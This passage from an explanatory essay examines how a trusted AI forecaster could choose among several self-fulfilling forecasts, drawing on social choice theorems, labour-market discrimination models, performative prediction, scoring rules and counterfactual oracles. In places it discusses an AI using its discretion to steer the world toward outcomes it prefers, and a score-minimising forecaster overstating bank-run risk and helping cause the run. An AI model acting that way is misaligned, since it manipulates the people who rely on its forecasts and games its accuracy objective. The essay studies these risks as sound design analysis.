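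Letting the planner use levels as well doesn't produce agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a theorem that Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers proved in 1978 for the case where both levels and units are comparable. They required a ranking rule to treat people alike and respect the Pareto principle, among other conditions. They also added a mild equity requirement, that a person who will be best off anyway should not always get their way. Only two kinds of rule meet these conditions: essentially the total, and *leximin*, which maximises the minimum and breaks ties by looking at the next-worst-off person. In the investment case, the total picks 0.9 and leximin picks 0.4. People who agree on every fact and all these conditions could therefore still choose the two outcomes furthest apart in the example.

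This is the best evidence that the ranking is a value judgment, and it holds even if there is a correct answer to whether region A's gain of 3 outweighs region B's loss of 2. Finding that answer would require moral reasoning, because the reaction function and the welfare figures are compatible with either answer.

### Two forecasts that mirror each other

Welfare figures alone sometimes can't determine which outcome a rule should choose. Suppose there are two fixed points, X and Y, and two groups. X is worth 2 to the first group and 1 to the second, while Y is worth 1 to the first and 2 to the second. X and Y have the same total, minimum and product. A rule that uses only these figures, and ignores the names of the groups and the labels of the options, can't choose between X and Y without a random element.

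A rule that ignores both the names of the groups and the labels of the options cannot choose between X, written as (2, 1), and Y, written as (1, 2). Suppose it announces X. If the names of the groups are swapped, X is written as (1, 2) and Y as (2, 1). The rule must still announce X, because it ignores the names of the groups and nothing else has changed. But Y now has the figures that X had before, so the rule must also announce Y, because it ignores the labels of the options. It can't announce both. The same reasoning applies if the rule announces Y at the start.

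Voting theorists know this as a conflict between three properties. *Anonymity* means it doesn't matter which voter holds which preference, *neutrality* means the rule treats all options alike, and *resoluteness* means the rule always returns a single winner. *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting* (2022) calls this conflict "one of the most basic facts in voting theory". The simplest example is an evenly split vote between two candidates.

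Hervé Moulin found out how far the problem extends. Bubboloni and Gori (2015), in *Resolute refinements of social choice correspondences*, state Moulin's 1983 theorem for rules that are also *efficient*, which means that they never select an option if every voter prefers some other one. With h voters and n options, a rule with all four properties exists only if

gcd(h, n!) = 1,

so that h has no factor greater than 1 in common with any whole number from 2 to n. For three forecasts, this means that the number of voters must not be divisible by 2 or 3. A committee of five or seven could have such a rule, while a committee of six or nine could not. Two groups can never have one, however many forecasts there are.

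Without the efficiency requirement, a rule can sometimes be anonymous, neutral and resolute, but it may have to choose a forecast that every group likes least. *Most Equitable Voting Rules* (2022) gives Moulin's condition, which is that these three properties cannot all hold exactly when the number of options is a sum of divisors of the number of voters, excluding the divisor 1. With two voters, the only such divisor is 2, and 3 is not a sum of twos, so a rule for two groups choosing among three forecasts can have all three properties. If one group ranks the forecasts X, Y, Z and the other ranks them Y, X, Z, then swapping the groups and also swapping X with Y leaves the rankings unchanged. An anonymous and neutral rule therefore cannot choose X over Y or Y over X, and because it must choose a single forecast, it has to choose Z, which both groups rank last.

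The investment forecast is not the worst case that these theorems describe. Region A ranks the forecasts 0.9, 0.6, 0.4, and region B ranks them in reverse. Swapping the regions and also swapping 0.4 with 0.9 leaves the pattern of rankings unchanged, and 0.6 is the only forecast that stays in place. A rule that uses only the rankings and ignores names and labels must therefore select 0.6. The rule does not compare welfare, but it assumes that fairness means counting each region's ranking equally, however much the region stands to gain or lose. It also fails to give an answer if a harm filter removes 0.9, because the regions then rank the remaining two forecasts in opposite orders.

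Feys (2026), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking*, extends the point beyond voting. In one example, a 2010 Wimbledon match reached 70–68 in the final set, and Wimbledon later capped final sets at 12–12, followed by a short playoff. Feys argues that this only moved the arbitrariness, since a 12–12 score favours neither player. Chess tournaments try one tie-break after another and, if all of them fail, use a coin flip or alphabetical order. Feys proves that every reasonable rule for breaking all ties has one part determined by the available information and another that somebody has to choose arbitrarily.

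A choice can be arbitrary without being a value judgment. Organizers who break a chess tournament's ties alphabetically aren't judging who deserves to win. The symmetry result therefore shows only that when two forecasts mirror each other, something other than people's welfare has to decide between them, which is weaker than what the four-premise argument was meant to prove. A coin toss is one way to decide. Stastny and colleagues note that in a symmetric game every impartial welfare formula selects a fair coin toss, if the players can arrange one.

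### Designers who have already had to choose

AI researchers faced this problem long before anyone proposed an AI that picks among forecasts. In 2003 Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall introduced *correlated Q-learning*, a method for teaching several software agents to play a game together. It relies on correlated equilibria, in which each player receives a recommended move and can't gain by ignoring it, much as drivers have no reason to ignore a traffic light. To learn, the agents need a single estimate of the payoff each can expect from any given point in the game. But a game can have many correlated equilibria with different payoffs, so the method needs a rule for selecting one.

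Greenwald and Hall offered four rules for choosing an equilibrium and gave them apt political names. The utilitarian rule maximises the sum of the players' payoffs, the egalitarian rule maximises the lowest payoff, and the republican rule maximises the highest payoff. Under the libertarian rule, each player finds the equilibrium that is best for itself and plays its own part in it. In the investment case, the utilitarian and republican rules would both select 0.9 and the egalitarian rule would select 0.4. The libertarian rule would not yield a forecast, because region A would choose 0.9, region B would choose 0.4, and the AI can make only one announcement.

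Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when designers choose different rules for picking the best outcome. In their simplest game, two players want to attend the same concert. Their payoffs are (4, 1) if both hear Bach, (2, 2) if both hear Stravinsky, and nothing if they go to different concerts. A rule that maximises the total payoff picks Bach, while one that maximises the lower payoff picks Stravinsky. A rule that maximises the product of the average payoffs picks a coin toss between the two concerts, which gives averages of 3 and 1.5 and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert alone.

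The researchers trained agents separately, then paired them in repeated versions of this game and in a more complex one where agents collect coins on a grid. Pairs that had learned to maximise the same welfare formula did slightly worse than agents that had trained together, and pairs with different formulas did much worse. In the coin game, some agents treated a partner's attempt at a different fair outcome as cheating and punished it. The researchers then built agents that could switch between formulas. These cooperated better, but when one was paired with an agent that couldn't switch, it ended up following that agent's formula.

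These were small games between artificial agents, so they offer only suggestive evidence about public forecasting. But a country could easily have two trusted forecasters. If one maximised the total and announced 0.9 while the other maximised the minimum and announced 0.4, investors would have no common number to follow, and both forecasts might turn out wrong.

A system with only one forecaster has a different weakness: its choice can look better supported over time. *Agentic Digital Twins* (2026) gives a toy example of a navigation service whose routing advice changes the traffic it measures. The service scores its settings by a mixture of average journey time and how much journey times vary. At one setting, the advice is the best possible for the traffic it produces, so the data keep confirming it, even though another setting might be better for a different objective. Similarly, an AI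 that had announced 0.9 every year could have a perfect record that contained no evidence about whether 0.4 or 0.6 would have been better.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, have given the danger a name. They define the *equilibrium selection risk* of deploying an AI system as

welfare at the old equilibrium − welfare at the new one,

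so the risk is positive if the system moves society to a worse equilibrium. They stress that this can happen even when the system is perfectly aligned and none of its individual actions is at fault. The definition leaves the welfare function open, with the sum and the minimum as examples.

Suppose investors have settled at 0.6 and the AI's next forecast moves them to 0.9. The equilibrium selection risk is 10 − 11 = −1 when measured by the total, which is an improvement. It is 3 − 1 = 2 when measured by the minimum and 21 − 10 = 11 when measured by the Nash product, both of which are losses. A general definition can reasonably leave the function open, since different users will care about different things, but a safety team testing a forecasting system for this risk would have to choose a function before it could tell whether the move to 0.9 was a failure or a success.

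## When different self-fulfilling forecasts favour different groups

The argument that choosing the best outcome requires a value judgment matters most if different groups often prefer different fixed points. The investment case can't show how often that happens, because it assumes welfare figures that give the two regions opposing preferences. Economists have studied the question most fully for employers' self-fulfilling beliefs about a group of workers. In the best-known model, everyone prefers the same fixed point. In a later model with different assumptions about production, one group can gain from the other's bad position.

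### How a belief about workers proves itself

Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, describe a labour market in which employers cannot see who has trained. Anyone can do a routine job, but only trained workers can do a more demanding and rewarding job well. Employers know each worker's group and result on an imperfect test. Workers decide whether to train before they meet an employer.

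In a simple numerical example of the model, the demanding job is worth 1 to any worker who gets it, and the cost of training varies evenly across the group from 0 to 1. An employer gains 1 by giving the job to a trained worker and loses 4 by giving it to an untrained one. Half of trained workers pass the test clearly and half get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 80% fail clearly and 20% get an unclear result. Employers give the job to everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so their opinion of the group matters only when a result is unclear.

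Suppose employers believe that half of the group has trained.

1. Among 100 workers, they expect unclear results from 25 trained and 10 untrained workers.
2. Promoting all 35 would gain 25 and lose 40, so employers promote none of them.
3. A trained worker then has a 50% chance of the demanding job, and an untrained worker has none. Training is therefore worth 0.5.
4. Everyone whose training costs less than 0.5 trains, which is half of the group.

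Employers who start out believing that 80% have trained also turn out right. They expect unclear results from 40 trained and 4 untrained workers, so promoting all 44 gains 40 and loses 16. A trained worker now always gets the demanding job, while an untrained worker gets it 20% of the time. Training is worth 0.8, so 80% of the group trains.

If a trusted AI forecast the share of the group that will train, any forecast below about 0.615 would lead to a share of 0.5, and any higher forecast would lead to 0.8. Forecasts of 0.5 and 0.8 would therefore be self-fulfilling. Two groups with identical abilities can end up with different shares, which is how Coate and Loury explain a stereotype that employers' experience keeps confirming.

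The choice between these two forecasts is easy because at 0.8, every worker in the group is better off, whether or not they train. Average welfare, after subtracting training costs, is 0.52 instead of 0.125, and employers earn 0.64 per worker instead of 0.25. The other group loses nothing, because wages are fixed and employers can promote as many people as they like. Coate and Loury prove more generally that whenever several beliefs about a group are self-confirming, the most optimistic one is best for both workers and employers.

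Even so, a market can get stuck at 0.5. Workers don't know which employer they will meet, so one lenient employer would not persuade them to train. Coate and Loury conclude that employers would have to act together or the government would have to step in. A trusted forecast of 0.8 might have the same effect if workers heard it before deciding whether to train. Requiring only equality between groups would not be enough, because two groups both at 0.5 are also equal.

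### The assumption that creates a conflict

Moro and Norman (2004), in *A general equilibrium model of statistical discrimination*, regard the lack of conflict between groups as a weakness of such models. If a dominant group gains nothing from another group's exclusion, it is hard to see why governments enforced it through Jim Crow or apartheid laws. In their own model, competition sets wages, which depend on how much skilled and routine work the economy has.

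They begin with a linear production function,

output = q × skilled work + u × routine work,

where q and u are constants. An extra unit of skilled work is always worth the same, however many people have trained. Each group's decisions can then be analysed separately, and the outcome in which both groups train at the highest self-confirming rate is Pareto better than every other equilibrium.

The conflict becomes possible when Moro and Norman assume instead that production is *strictly quasi-concave*. In their model, this means that as the ratio of skilled to routine work rises, an extra unit of skilled work becomes worth less relative to an extra unit of routine work. If more members of one group (the Blues) train, skilled work becomes more plentiful and its value falls, while the value of routine work rises. Members of the other group (the Greens) then have less to gain from training, so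 fewer of them train.

The falling value of skilled work affects Blues too, but employers' growing confidence in them may offset it. When more Blues train, a Blue with a good test result is more likely to be trained, so employers pay such workers more. Greens get no such benefit. The conflict therefore also depends on employers being unable to observe training directly. If they could, the reward for training would be the same for both groups, and the unequal equilibrium would disappear.

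Moro and Norman illustrate this with two groups of equal size and a test that is right two-thirds of the time. Their figures for average welfare are below, followed by a row for the same equilibrium with the groups' roles reversed.

| Outcome | Greens who train | Blues who train | Welfare of Greens | Welfare of Blues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 27% | 27% | 0.320 | 0.320 |
| Blues ahead | 10% | 55% | 0.309 | 0.416 |
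| Greens ahead | 55% | 10% | 0.416 | 0.309 |

Greens can't change the outcome in the middle row by themselves. As long as 55% of Blues train, the Greens' best response is to train at a rate of 10%, so a forecast that 27% of Greens will train comes true only if the Blues' rate also falls to 27%. That change would reduce the Blues' welfare by about a quarter and raise the Greens' by less than 4%.

The welfare formulas give different rankings here, much as they do for investment. The minimum ranks the equal outcome highest, while the total ranks an unequal one highest. But the total can't rank "Blues ahead" against "Greens ahead", because these forecasts are mirror images and any impartial formula scores them the same.

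Strict quasi-concavity makes a conflict possible but does not guarantee one. When Moro and Norman raise the cost of training, nobody trains in the equal outcome and the economy produces nothing. There is also an unequal outcome in which 39% of Blues and no Greens train. Both groups are better off in it because production gives everyone a wage, so an unequal forecast can be Pareto better than an equal one. These examples are illustrations, not estimates for a real economy, so we can't tell from them which pattern is more common.

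A law can also create a conflict. In the first model, with the Blues at 0.8 and the Greens at 0.5, a quota might require employers to promote the same share of each group. If Blues are more than 88% of the workforce, employers comply most cheaply by promoting some Greens who clearly failed the test, which weakens the Greens' reason to train. Under Coate and Loury's equations, the self-confirming rates for Greens are now 20% and 80%, and only 20% is stable. Counting only the job and the cost of training, Greens do better at 20%, because even the untrained get the demanding job 80% of the time. Employers do much worse at 20%, so they and the Greens now prefer different rates, whereas everyone agreed before the quota.

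This may not be the likely result of a real quota. In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the model in a laboratory and easily reproduced the benign equilibrium, in which the quota ends the stereotype.

### Stable predictions that fail a group

A machine-learning system can reach a fixed point without anyone choosing it. A company trains a model on current data, people react to the model, and the company retrains it on the new data, repeatedly. If this process settles, the resulting model is *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best fit for the data its own use produces. *Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives two toy cases in which a stable model serves one group badly.

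In one case, a service makes a single prediction for all its users. The right answer is 1 for the larger group, which starts with 70% of the users, and 0 for the smaller group. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is 0.7, which gives a squared error of 0.09 for the larger group and 0.49 for the smaller one. Users leave if the service works badly for them, and the larger group's share rises from 70% to 74%. Retraining then moves the prediction to 0.74, which is even worse for the smaller group. This continues until the smaller group is gone and the service predicts 1, which is correct for every remaining user.

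The same equations have two other fixed points. In one, the smaller group takes over and the larger group disappears. In the other, the groups are equal in size and the prediction is 0.5. The average squared error is 0.25 at the even split and zero when either group has disappeared, so choosing the most accurate fixed point would mean driving out one of the groups. The even split is also fragile, because at 51% to 49%, retraining would start to push the smaller group out.

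The other case concerns a threshold for accepting applicants. Their original scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and those with at least 0.5 are qualified. Applicants can inflate their scores without becoming any more qualified. The larger group, again 70% of the population, can add 0.2 times the threshold, while the smaller group can add only 0.01 times the threshold. As the company retrains, it raises the threshold to keep out unqualified members of the larger group. The process settles when

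threshold = 0.5 + 0.2 × threshold,

which gives 0.625. At that point the model is 100% accurate for the larger group and 88% accurate for the smaller one. Its errors are all qualified members of the smaller group, with original scores between 0.5 and about 0.62, who can't inflate their scores enough to pass.

Stability does not protect a group, but neither case shows that a good alternative was available. The threshold case has only one fixed point, so no rule for choosing among fixed points could have helped the smaller group. Jin and colleagues propose changing what the company trains the model to do. They find that some standard fairness corrections can stop the process from settling, and they design others that reduce the unfairness while keeping the process stable.

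*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility* takes another route to the same end.

The mechanism in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) gives both groups the same error rates once people have reacted, but does so by treating the groups differently. In both proposals, designers make the value judgment when they design the system, before there is any choice between fixed points.

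### Credit: a conflict that may disappear

Lending has a similar feedback loop, because a loan can change the borrower's creditworthiness. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) ask whether a lender has to give up profit to treat groups more fairly. They compare lending policies before and after one round of loans, repayments and defaults. One round is not a fixed point, but the comparison does measure who gains.

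A lender would just break even on some applicants. If one of them gets a loan and repays it, their credit score rises and the next loan is profitable. If they default, their score falls and the lender can turn them down next time at no further cost. Accepting slightly more of these applicants therefore costs the lender almost nothing now and raises its profit later. Using American credit scores for white and Black borrowers, Valdrighi and colleagues found that for policies that put little weight on fairness, there was a fairer policy that was at least as good for the lender.

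Whether anyone loses depends on what "fairer" means. If it means improving the position of the worst-off group, the fairer policy never lowers any group's acceptance rate. If it means narrowing the gap between groups, the lender may also accept fewer people from the advantaged group.

Borrowers can lose as well. If repaying adds 50 points to a credit score and defaulting removes 150, a loan lowers the expected score of anyone whose chance of repaying is below 75%. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that a lender judged by the accuracy of its decisions can appear to improve because defaults have made some borrowers easier to classify. A lender's gain therefore doesn't prove that borrowers are better off.

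Refusals can have lasting effects too. In the lending simulation in *Simulating Eutopia* (2026), a group that lenders repeatedly turn down applies less often, and so produces less of the data a model would need to serve it fairly. The simulation assumes this reaction, so it illustrates how a gap could persist but doesn't measure how often one does.

### Forecasts that nearly everyone prefers

A run on a sound bank is the clearest case of a shared interest. The bank can pay everyone if its depositors stay calm, and a run destroys value instead of transferring it to someone else. Depositors, borrowers and staff all prefer the forecast of calm. The few who lose from it are the speculator who bet against the bank and perhaps a rival that would have picked up its customers or an investor who hoped to buy its assets cheaply.

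A forecast of calm is good for all depositors only if the bank is sound. If the bank can't repay everyone, depositors are competing for a fixed sum, and the forecast helps those who quietly withdraw in time and hurts those who believe it and stay.

People can also be stuck in an outcome that is bad for all of them. *Heterogeneous Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning in Coordination Games* (2026) proves that a population can settle into a stable split between two actions even though every member would do better if they all chose the same one. A forecast that moved everyone to the better action would be a Pareto improvement, at least within the model.

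Traffic guidance is harder to classify because the journey-time scores that guide the navigation service in *Agentic Digital Twins* do not show whether faster journeys for some drivers leave other drivers or neighbourhoods worse off.

### When the choice divides people

Nobody appears to have counted how often different self-fulfilling forecasts favour different groups, and most of the evidence comes from models. The premise should therefore be that sometimes, not often, no remaining forecast is Pareto better than the others. The models do suggest what to look for in a particular case.

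Self-fulfilling forecasts may favour different groups when the groups share a fixed amount of something. Region A's share of investment can rise only if region B's falls, whereas in Coate and Loury's model promotions in one group don't reduce promotions in the other. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) finds that when resources are limited and each generation's success affects the next, groups that start out equal can become unequal, even under fair selection rules. If belonging to the advantaged group brings further advantages, the other group may lose access altogether.

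How the groups affect each other also matters. Volpe (2026), in *Discrete Choice with Generalized Social Interactions*, models people who choose between two options and may want either to match people of other types or to differ from them. If everyone wants to match everyone else, and every type would lean towards the same option without social influence, one equilibrium is best for all types on average, though individuals with unusual tastes may still prefer another.

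That agreement can break down in two ways. The types may prefer different options, like the concertgoers who want to go together but disagree about Bach and Stravinsky. Or they may want to differ from each other. In Volpe's example, two types of people would each benefit from a vaccine, but each type prefers not to do what the other does. If these preferences are strong enough, there is one equilibrium in which most of the first type get vaccinated and another in which most of the second type do. Each type prefers the equilibrium in which most of its own members get vaccinated. Volpe's data from Tennessee classrooms and a Kenyan deworming programme show people conforming more to others like themselves. People can do this without wanting to differ from other types, so the data don't establish that such conflicts are common.

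The people who react to a forecast may also differ from the people affected by the result. In the running example, the investors all want to match each other and might be equally happy with any of the three forecasts. The conflict is between the residents of the two regions, who don't make the investments. A forecaster that asked only its users which fixed point they preferred would miss this conflict.

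Finally, a conflict can shrink if the winners compensate the losers. Suppose the AI announces 0.9 and the government can move welfare from region A to region B without waste. The forecast alone gives A 10 and B 1. A transfer of 3 would leave them with 7 and 4, which is Pareto better than the 0.6 forecast (7 and 3) and the 0.4 forecast (4 and 4). But if the government never makes the transfer, B is left with 1.

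Compensation doesn't settle every disagreement. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (2025) notes that people who all prefer a deal to no deal may still disagree about who gets more of the gains, and suggests agreeing on a default such as an equal split. Announcing 0.9 instead of 0.4 creates 3 extra units of welfare. A transfer of 3 from region A to region B would leave region A with the whole gain, while a transfer of 4.5 would split it equally and leave each region with 5.5. Region A would then be worse off than under a forecast of 0.6, so its residents could object that 0.4 was the wrong baseline.

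## Rules meant to avoid a value judgment

A designer who would rather not weigh region A against region B could adopt a rule that doesn't mention their welfare, such as "announce the lowest fixed point". Under this rule, the AI publishes 0.4 in the investment case and a 10% chance of a run in the bank case. The rule also leaves the AI no *discretion* over which fixed point to announce. But if a reader asks for the chance that the bank will avoid a run, the fixed points are 10%, 40% and 90%, and the AI publishes 10%, which makes a run very likely. The rule's effect on depositors therefore depends on how the question is worded, which few people would want.

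Removing the system's discretion is still worthwhile. Heitzig worries that a capable system could use any freedom to choose among forecasts to bring about outcomes it prefers, such as worlds that are easier to predict. A fixed rule guards against this, but it may not spare the designer a value judgment.

### Letting accuracy decide

All three fixed points in the investment case have zero error, so aiming for accuracy, a forecaster's natural goal, doesn't help choose among them.

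Forecasts of probabilities are different. A bank either has a run or doesn't, so even a correct forecast of 10% is some distance from what happens. If the AI announces a self-fulfilling probability p, the event happens with probability p, and the squared error is then (1 − p)². Otherwise the squared error is p². On average it is

p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

In Heitzig's start-up case, the expected squared error is 0.09 for a forecast of 0.1 and 0.16 for a forecast of 0.8. A rule that minimises squared error therefore selects 0.1 over 0.8, whatever failure would mean for the founder and her staff. Forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 tie at 0.09, so the rule doesn't decide between them. Forecasts of 10% and 90% for a bank run tie in the same way, so the rule doesn't favour calm over panic.

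Even the investment case changes if the question is where one randomly chosen dollar will go. The expected squared error is then 0.24 for forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6 but 0.09 for 0.9, because a dollar's destination is easiest to guess when nearly all the dollars go to the same place. Region A would therefore get its preferred outcome, 0.9, because of how the question was phrased.

This pull towards extreme forecasts occurs under every *strictly proper scoring rule*, meaning one that gives a forecaster who can't influence the event the best expected score only for reporting its true belief. Oesterheld and colleagues build on a theorem that ties every such rule to a strictly convex function G, whose graph curves upwards like a bowl. A self-fulfilling forecast p has an expected score of G(p), so when there are several fixed points, the lowest or the highest of them always has the best score.

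Which forecast the AI picks depends on the scoring rule. Suppose the newspaper's AI loses points equal to its squared error and gets a bonus of one point if there is no run. The bonus doesn't change the best report for a forecaster that can't influence depositors. For one that can, the expected score at a fixed point is (1 − p)², where p is the forecast probability of a run. That is 0.81 for the 10% forecast and 0.01 for the 90% forecast. If the bonus is for a run instead, the scores swap and the AI announces 90%. Both rules reward honest weather forecasts equally well, so a designer can't choose between them for bank runs on accuracy alone.

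Minimizing squared error creates a further problem if the AI can announce any number, not just a fixed point. In the bank-run example, announcing that a run is certain would make its true probability 94.6%. The expected squared error would be 0.054, which is lower than at any of the three fixed points, so an AI that only minimized squared error would overstate the danger and help cause the run. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that under fairly mild assumptions the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point. They also show that designers can tune the scoring rule to bring that forecast as close to a fixed point as they like when there are two possible outcomes, but not when there are more. It is therefore safer to use accuracy to choose between fixed points than to make it the AI's goal.

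Perdomo gives an example in which two common standards of accuracy, calibration and squared error, favor different forecasts. The event's probability is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is at most 50%, and one point below it otherwise. A forecaster that switches at random between 50% and slightly above 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, because the event happens about half the time. But its expected squared error is about 0.25, the highest possible here. Announcing either 0% or 100% would cut the error to 0.01, even though announcing 0% makes the event almost impossible and announcing 100% makes it almost certain.

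### Retraining for accuracy

Developers of most machine-learning systems retrain them on recent data, which seems more innocent than having them search through possible futures for the one they can predict most accurately. Góis, Mofakhami and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of this retraining when people depend on each other, in *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design*.

In their model, members of a group can each contribute to preventing a disaster, and the group succeeds if enough of them do. For example, ten people each start with 1 unit of wealth, and contributing costs 0.2 units. If fewer than five contribute, there is a 40% chance that everyone loses the 1 unit they started with. A forecaster publishes a prediction of what each person will do, and everyone trusts it. People then contribute only if they expect exactly four others to, because otherwise their contribution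 doesn't change whether the group reaches five.

Two kinds of forecast are self-fulfilling. If the AI names five people who will contribute, each of them sees that their contribution is needed, and the other five see no need to contribute. Contributors end up with 0.8 and the others with 1. If the AI predicts that nobody will contribute, nobody does, since a single contribution would be wasted, and everyone expects to end up with 0.6. The two forecasts are equally accurate, but the first outcome is Pareto better.

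Now suppose the developers start with some arbitrary forecast and retrain the AI after each round to predict what people did last time.

1. The first forecast names four contributors. Those four expect only three others to contribute, so they don't bother. The remaining six each expect exactly four others, so all six contribute.
2. The second forecast names those six. Everyone now believes that the group will succeed without them, and nobody contributes.
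3. The third forecast names nobody. It comes true, and so does every later one.

Every first forecast leads to no contributors unless it is exactly five. If each number from 0 to 10 is equally likely as the first forecast, the chance of ending with no contributors is 10 in 11. For a hundred people who need fifty contributors, it is 100 in 101. Góis and colleagues prove more generally that when everyone belongs to one group, retraining settles within two steps, and the probability that nobody contributes approaches 1 as the group grows.

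They also ran simulations in which people belonged to overlapping groups in a network and lost trust in a forecaster that was often wrong. A neural network trained for accuracy led to very little cooperation unless groups could succeed with only a small fraction of their members contributing. A network trained to increase the number of successful groups led to better outcomes for people but made less accurate forecasts. No rule for choosing between fixed points could remove this conflict entirely. For three people in a chain with a threshold of two-thirds, for example, the only self-fulfilling forecast is that nobody will contribute.

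The theorem assumes that people trust the forecast completely and calculate exactly whether the group needs them. Real groups are less fragile, and some people contribute anyway. The result shows that an accurate forecaster can settle on an outcome that is worse for everyone and that nobody chose, but it doesn't show that retraining usually leads to bad outcomes.

Góis and colleagues relate this to a debate in philosophy about how to evaluate models that influence what they predict. One view is that people should judge such models partly by their consequences, which brings moral values into the choice of model. The rival view is that modellers should aim for stable, accurate predictions that allow for people's reactions. Góis and colleagues reply that aiming for such predictions may reflect moral values too, and that in their model it makes people worse off.

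A designer could instead prefer the least extreme forecast. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview of LawZero's design, suggests picking the forecast that "commits the least about the future" and describes this choice as blind to consequences. If this means the probability closest to 50%, the rule selects a 60% chance of a bank run, and in the start-up case it selects 0.8, the fixed point that a small error would upset. Minimising squared error rejects both forecasts. The two rules are equally blind to consequences but recommend opposite forecasts, so blindness to consequences can't be the reason for preferring either rule.

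### Starting from the world without a forecast

If the trouble comes from the forecast's influence, the AI could predict what would happen if nobody read the forecast. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, a question-answering AI that chooses its answer as if nobody will read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) explains that a subsystem occasionally erases the answer before users see it, and the design uses these erasures to make the oracle always give the answer that would be most accurate if nobody read it. In a variant, the erasures happen only in the imagined world that the AI uses for planning.

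As intended, this leaves the AI no reason to look for a convenient self-fulfilling prophecy. The design also suits warnings. A government asks how many homes a river will flood if nobody acts so that people can act and keep the forecast from coming true.

The counterfactual answer for the investment forecast is a single number, 0.55, so the AI has nothing to choose. But publishing 0.55 moves the share to 0.6, so the AI has in effect selected the middle fixed point while announcing a different number. If a rumour about the bank were spreading, the newspaper's AI would publish 85%, the chance of a run expected if it published no forecast, and this would raise the chance to about 86%.

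Heitzig objects that the counterfactual describes the wrong world. Anyone who reads the answer knows that the premise "nobody reads this" is false, and already knew when they asked that it would be. Investors want to know where the money will go now that the forecast is public, but 0.55 is the forecast for a world where nobody reads it.

A careful label might help, such as "this is where things stood before we published". Góis and colleagues call such a forecast a snapshot and warn that people may take it for a prediction of what will happen next. They add that the number of snapshots also affects the result. Suppose the chance of a bank run would be 30% without a forecast. If publishing 30% lowers it to about 25%, and publishing 25% lowers it to about 20%, somebody has to decide when to stop publishing updates.

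LawZero uses counterfactual questions differently. Fornasiere and colleagues describe training the model only on questions about what would happen if it gave the answer q, for many values of q. These questions account for the reader's reaction, so Heitzig's objection doesn't apply to them. Training this way keeps the model from learning to favour one future over another, but the Scaffold still has to choose a forecast. Fornasiere and colleagues say that getting accurate answers to these questions is still an open problem.

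#### Silence

The AI could refuse to answer whenever it finds more than one fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues mention a related policy of using a forecaster only where there is a unique and desirable fixed point. Deciding whether a fixed point is desirable still requires a value judgment, but the policy needs that condition because a unique fixed point can be terrible.

Refusing to forecast also has consequences. For example, if the rumour about the bank is already spreading, a run is likely to follow. A designer who still prefers silence might say that the AI is less responsible for what it allows than for what it causes. That is a moral distinction, though many people accept it.

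#### The present state as the starting point

The outcome of retraining also depends on the starting share of investment. Suppose the AI always forecasts the share it last observed. If that was 0.55, the first forecast leads to 0.6, and the AI announces 0.6 from then on. If it was 0.45, the share moves to 0.4 and stays there in the same way. A difference of 10 percentage points in the starting share becomes a permanent difference of 20, worth 3 units of welfare to region A and 1 to region B.

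There are good reasons to respect the present state, since people have made plans around it and an AI that keeps to it is hard to accuse of taking sides. But people can still challenge it as a baseline. In Coate and Loury's labour market, an AI that starts from the present could forecast 0.5 every year, although workers and employers would both do better at 0.8. In Moro and Norman's labour market, it could keep the Blues ahead indefinitely, and a Green could fairly ask why the past should determine the forecast.

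Earlier forecasts also change the baseline. If an AI announces 0.9 for ten years, suppliers and skilled workers will gather in region A, and the share would probably be close to 0.9 even without a new forecast. LawZero's design doesn't prevent this. Bengio and colleagues bar the effects of a model's forecasts from influencing that model's own training, but they allow those effects to enter a later model's data as ordinary observations, so the later model's baseline includes the effects of earlier forecasts.

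### Reporting a set of numbers

Heitzig's own proposal is the most thorough attempt to eliminate the choice. The AI reports a set of probabilities instead of a single one, and a mathematical rule determines the set.

The set should be self-fulfilling in some sense. Let C be the set and f(C) the probability that results from announcing it. The obvious definition requires only that f(C) lies in C, but this is too weak. In the start-up case, the set containing only 0.1 passes, and so does the set containing only 0.9. These sets have no element in common, so there is no single smallest set, and the designer again has to pick. The useless answer "somewhere between 0 and 1" also passes.

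Heitzig therefore asks for more. Readers who hear a set may settle on some part of it and act on that. The set must contain every result that could follow from their doing so, and nothing else:

C = { f(C′) : C′ is a part of C }.

The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer. The result of giving no answer, which is 0.4 in the start-up case, therefore belongs to every acceptable set. The Knaster-Tarski theorem guarantees that a smallest acceptable set exists. To approach it, the AI starts with the empty set, adds the result of giving no answer, and then repeatedly adds the results of announcing each part of the set it has so far.

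For the founder, the process starts at the baseline of 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lead to about 0.31, the next step adds a value near 0.27, and later values fall towards 0.1. On a fine grid of probabilities, the smallest set consists of everything from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus scattered points up to 0.40. It leaves out 0.8 and 0.9. Because the baseline is below 0.8, the tipping point between the pessimistic and optimistic outcomes, the process never reaches the optimistic ones.

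Heitzig also offers an even-handed version, the smallest acceptable set that contains the baseline and every self-fulfilling number. In the start-up case, that set is the interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

The two sets affect the founder differently. Heitzig assumes that she reacts to the middle of the range she hears, and that a wide range unsettles her and pulls the result back towards 0.4. The table applies Heitzig's formula to each possible announcement.

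| Announcement | Resulting chance of success |
|---|---|
| No answer | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 |
| Smallest set (from 0.10 to 0.40, with gaps) | about 0.22 |
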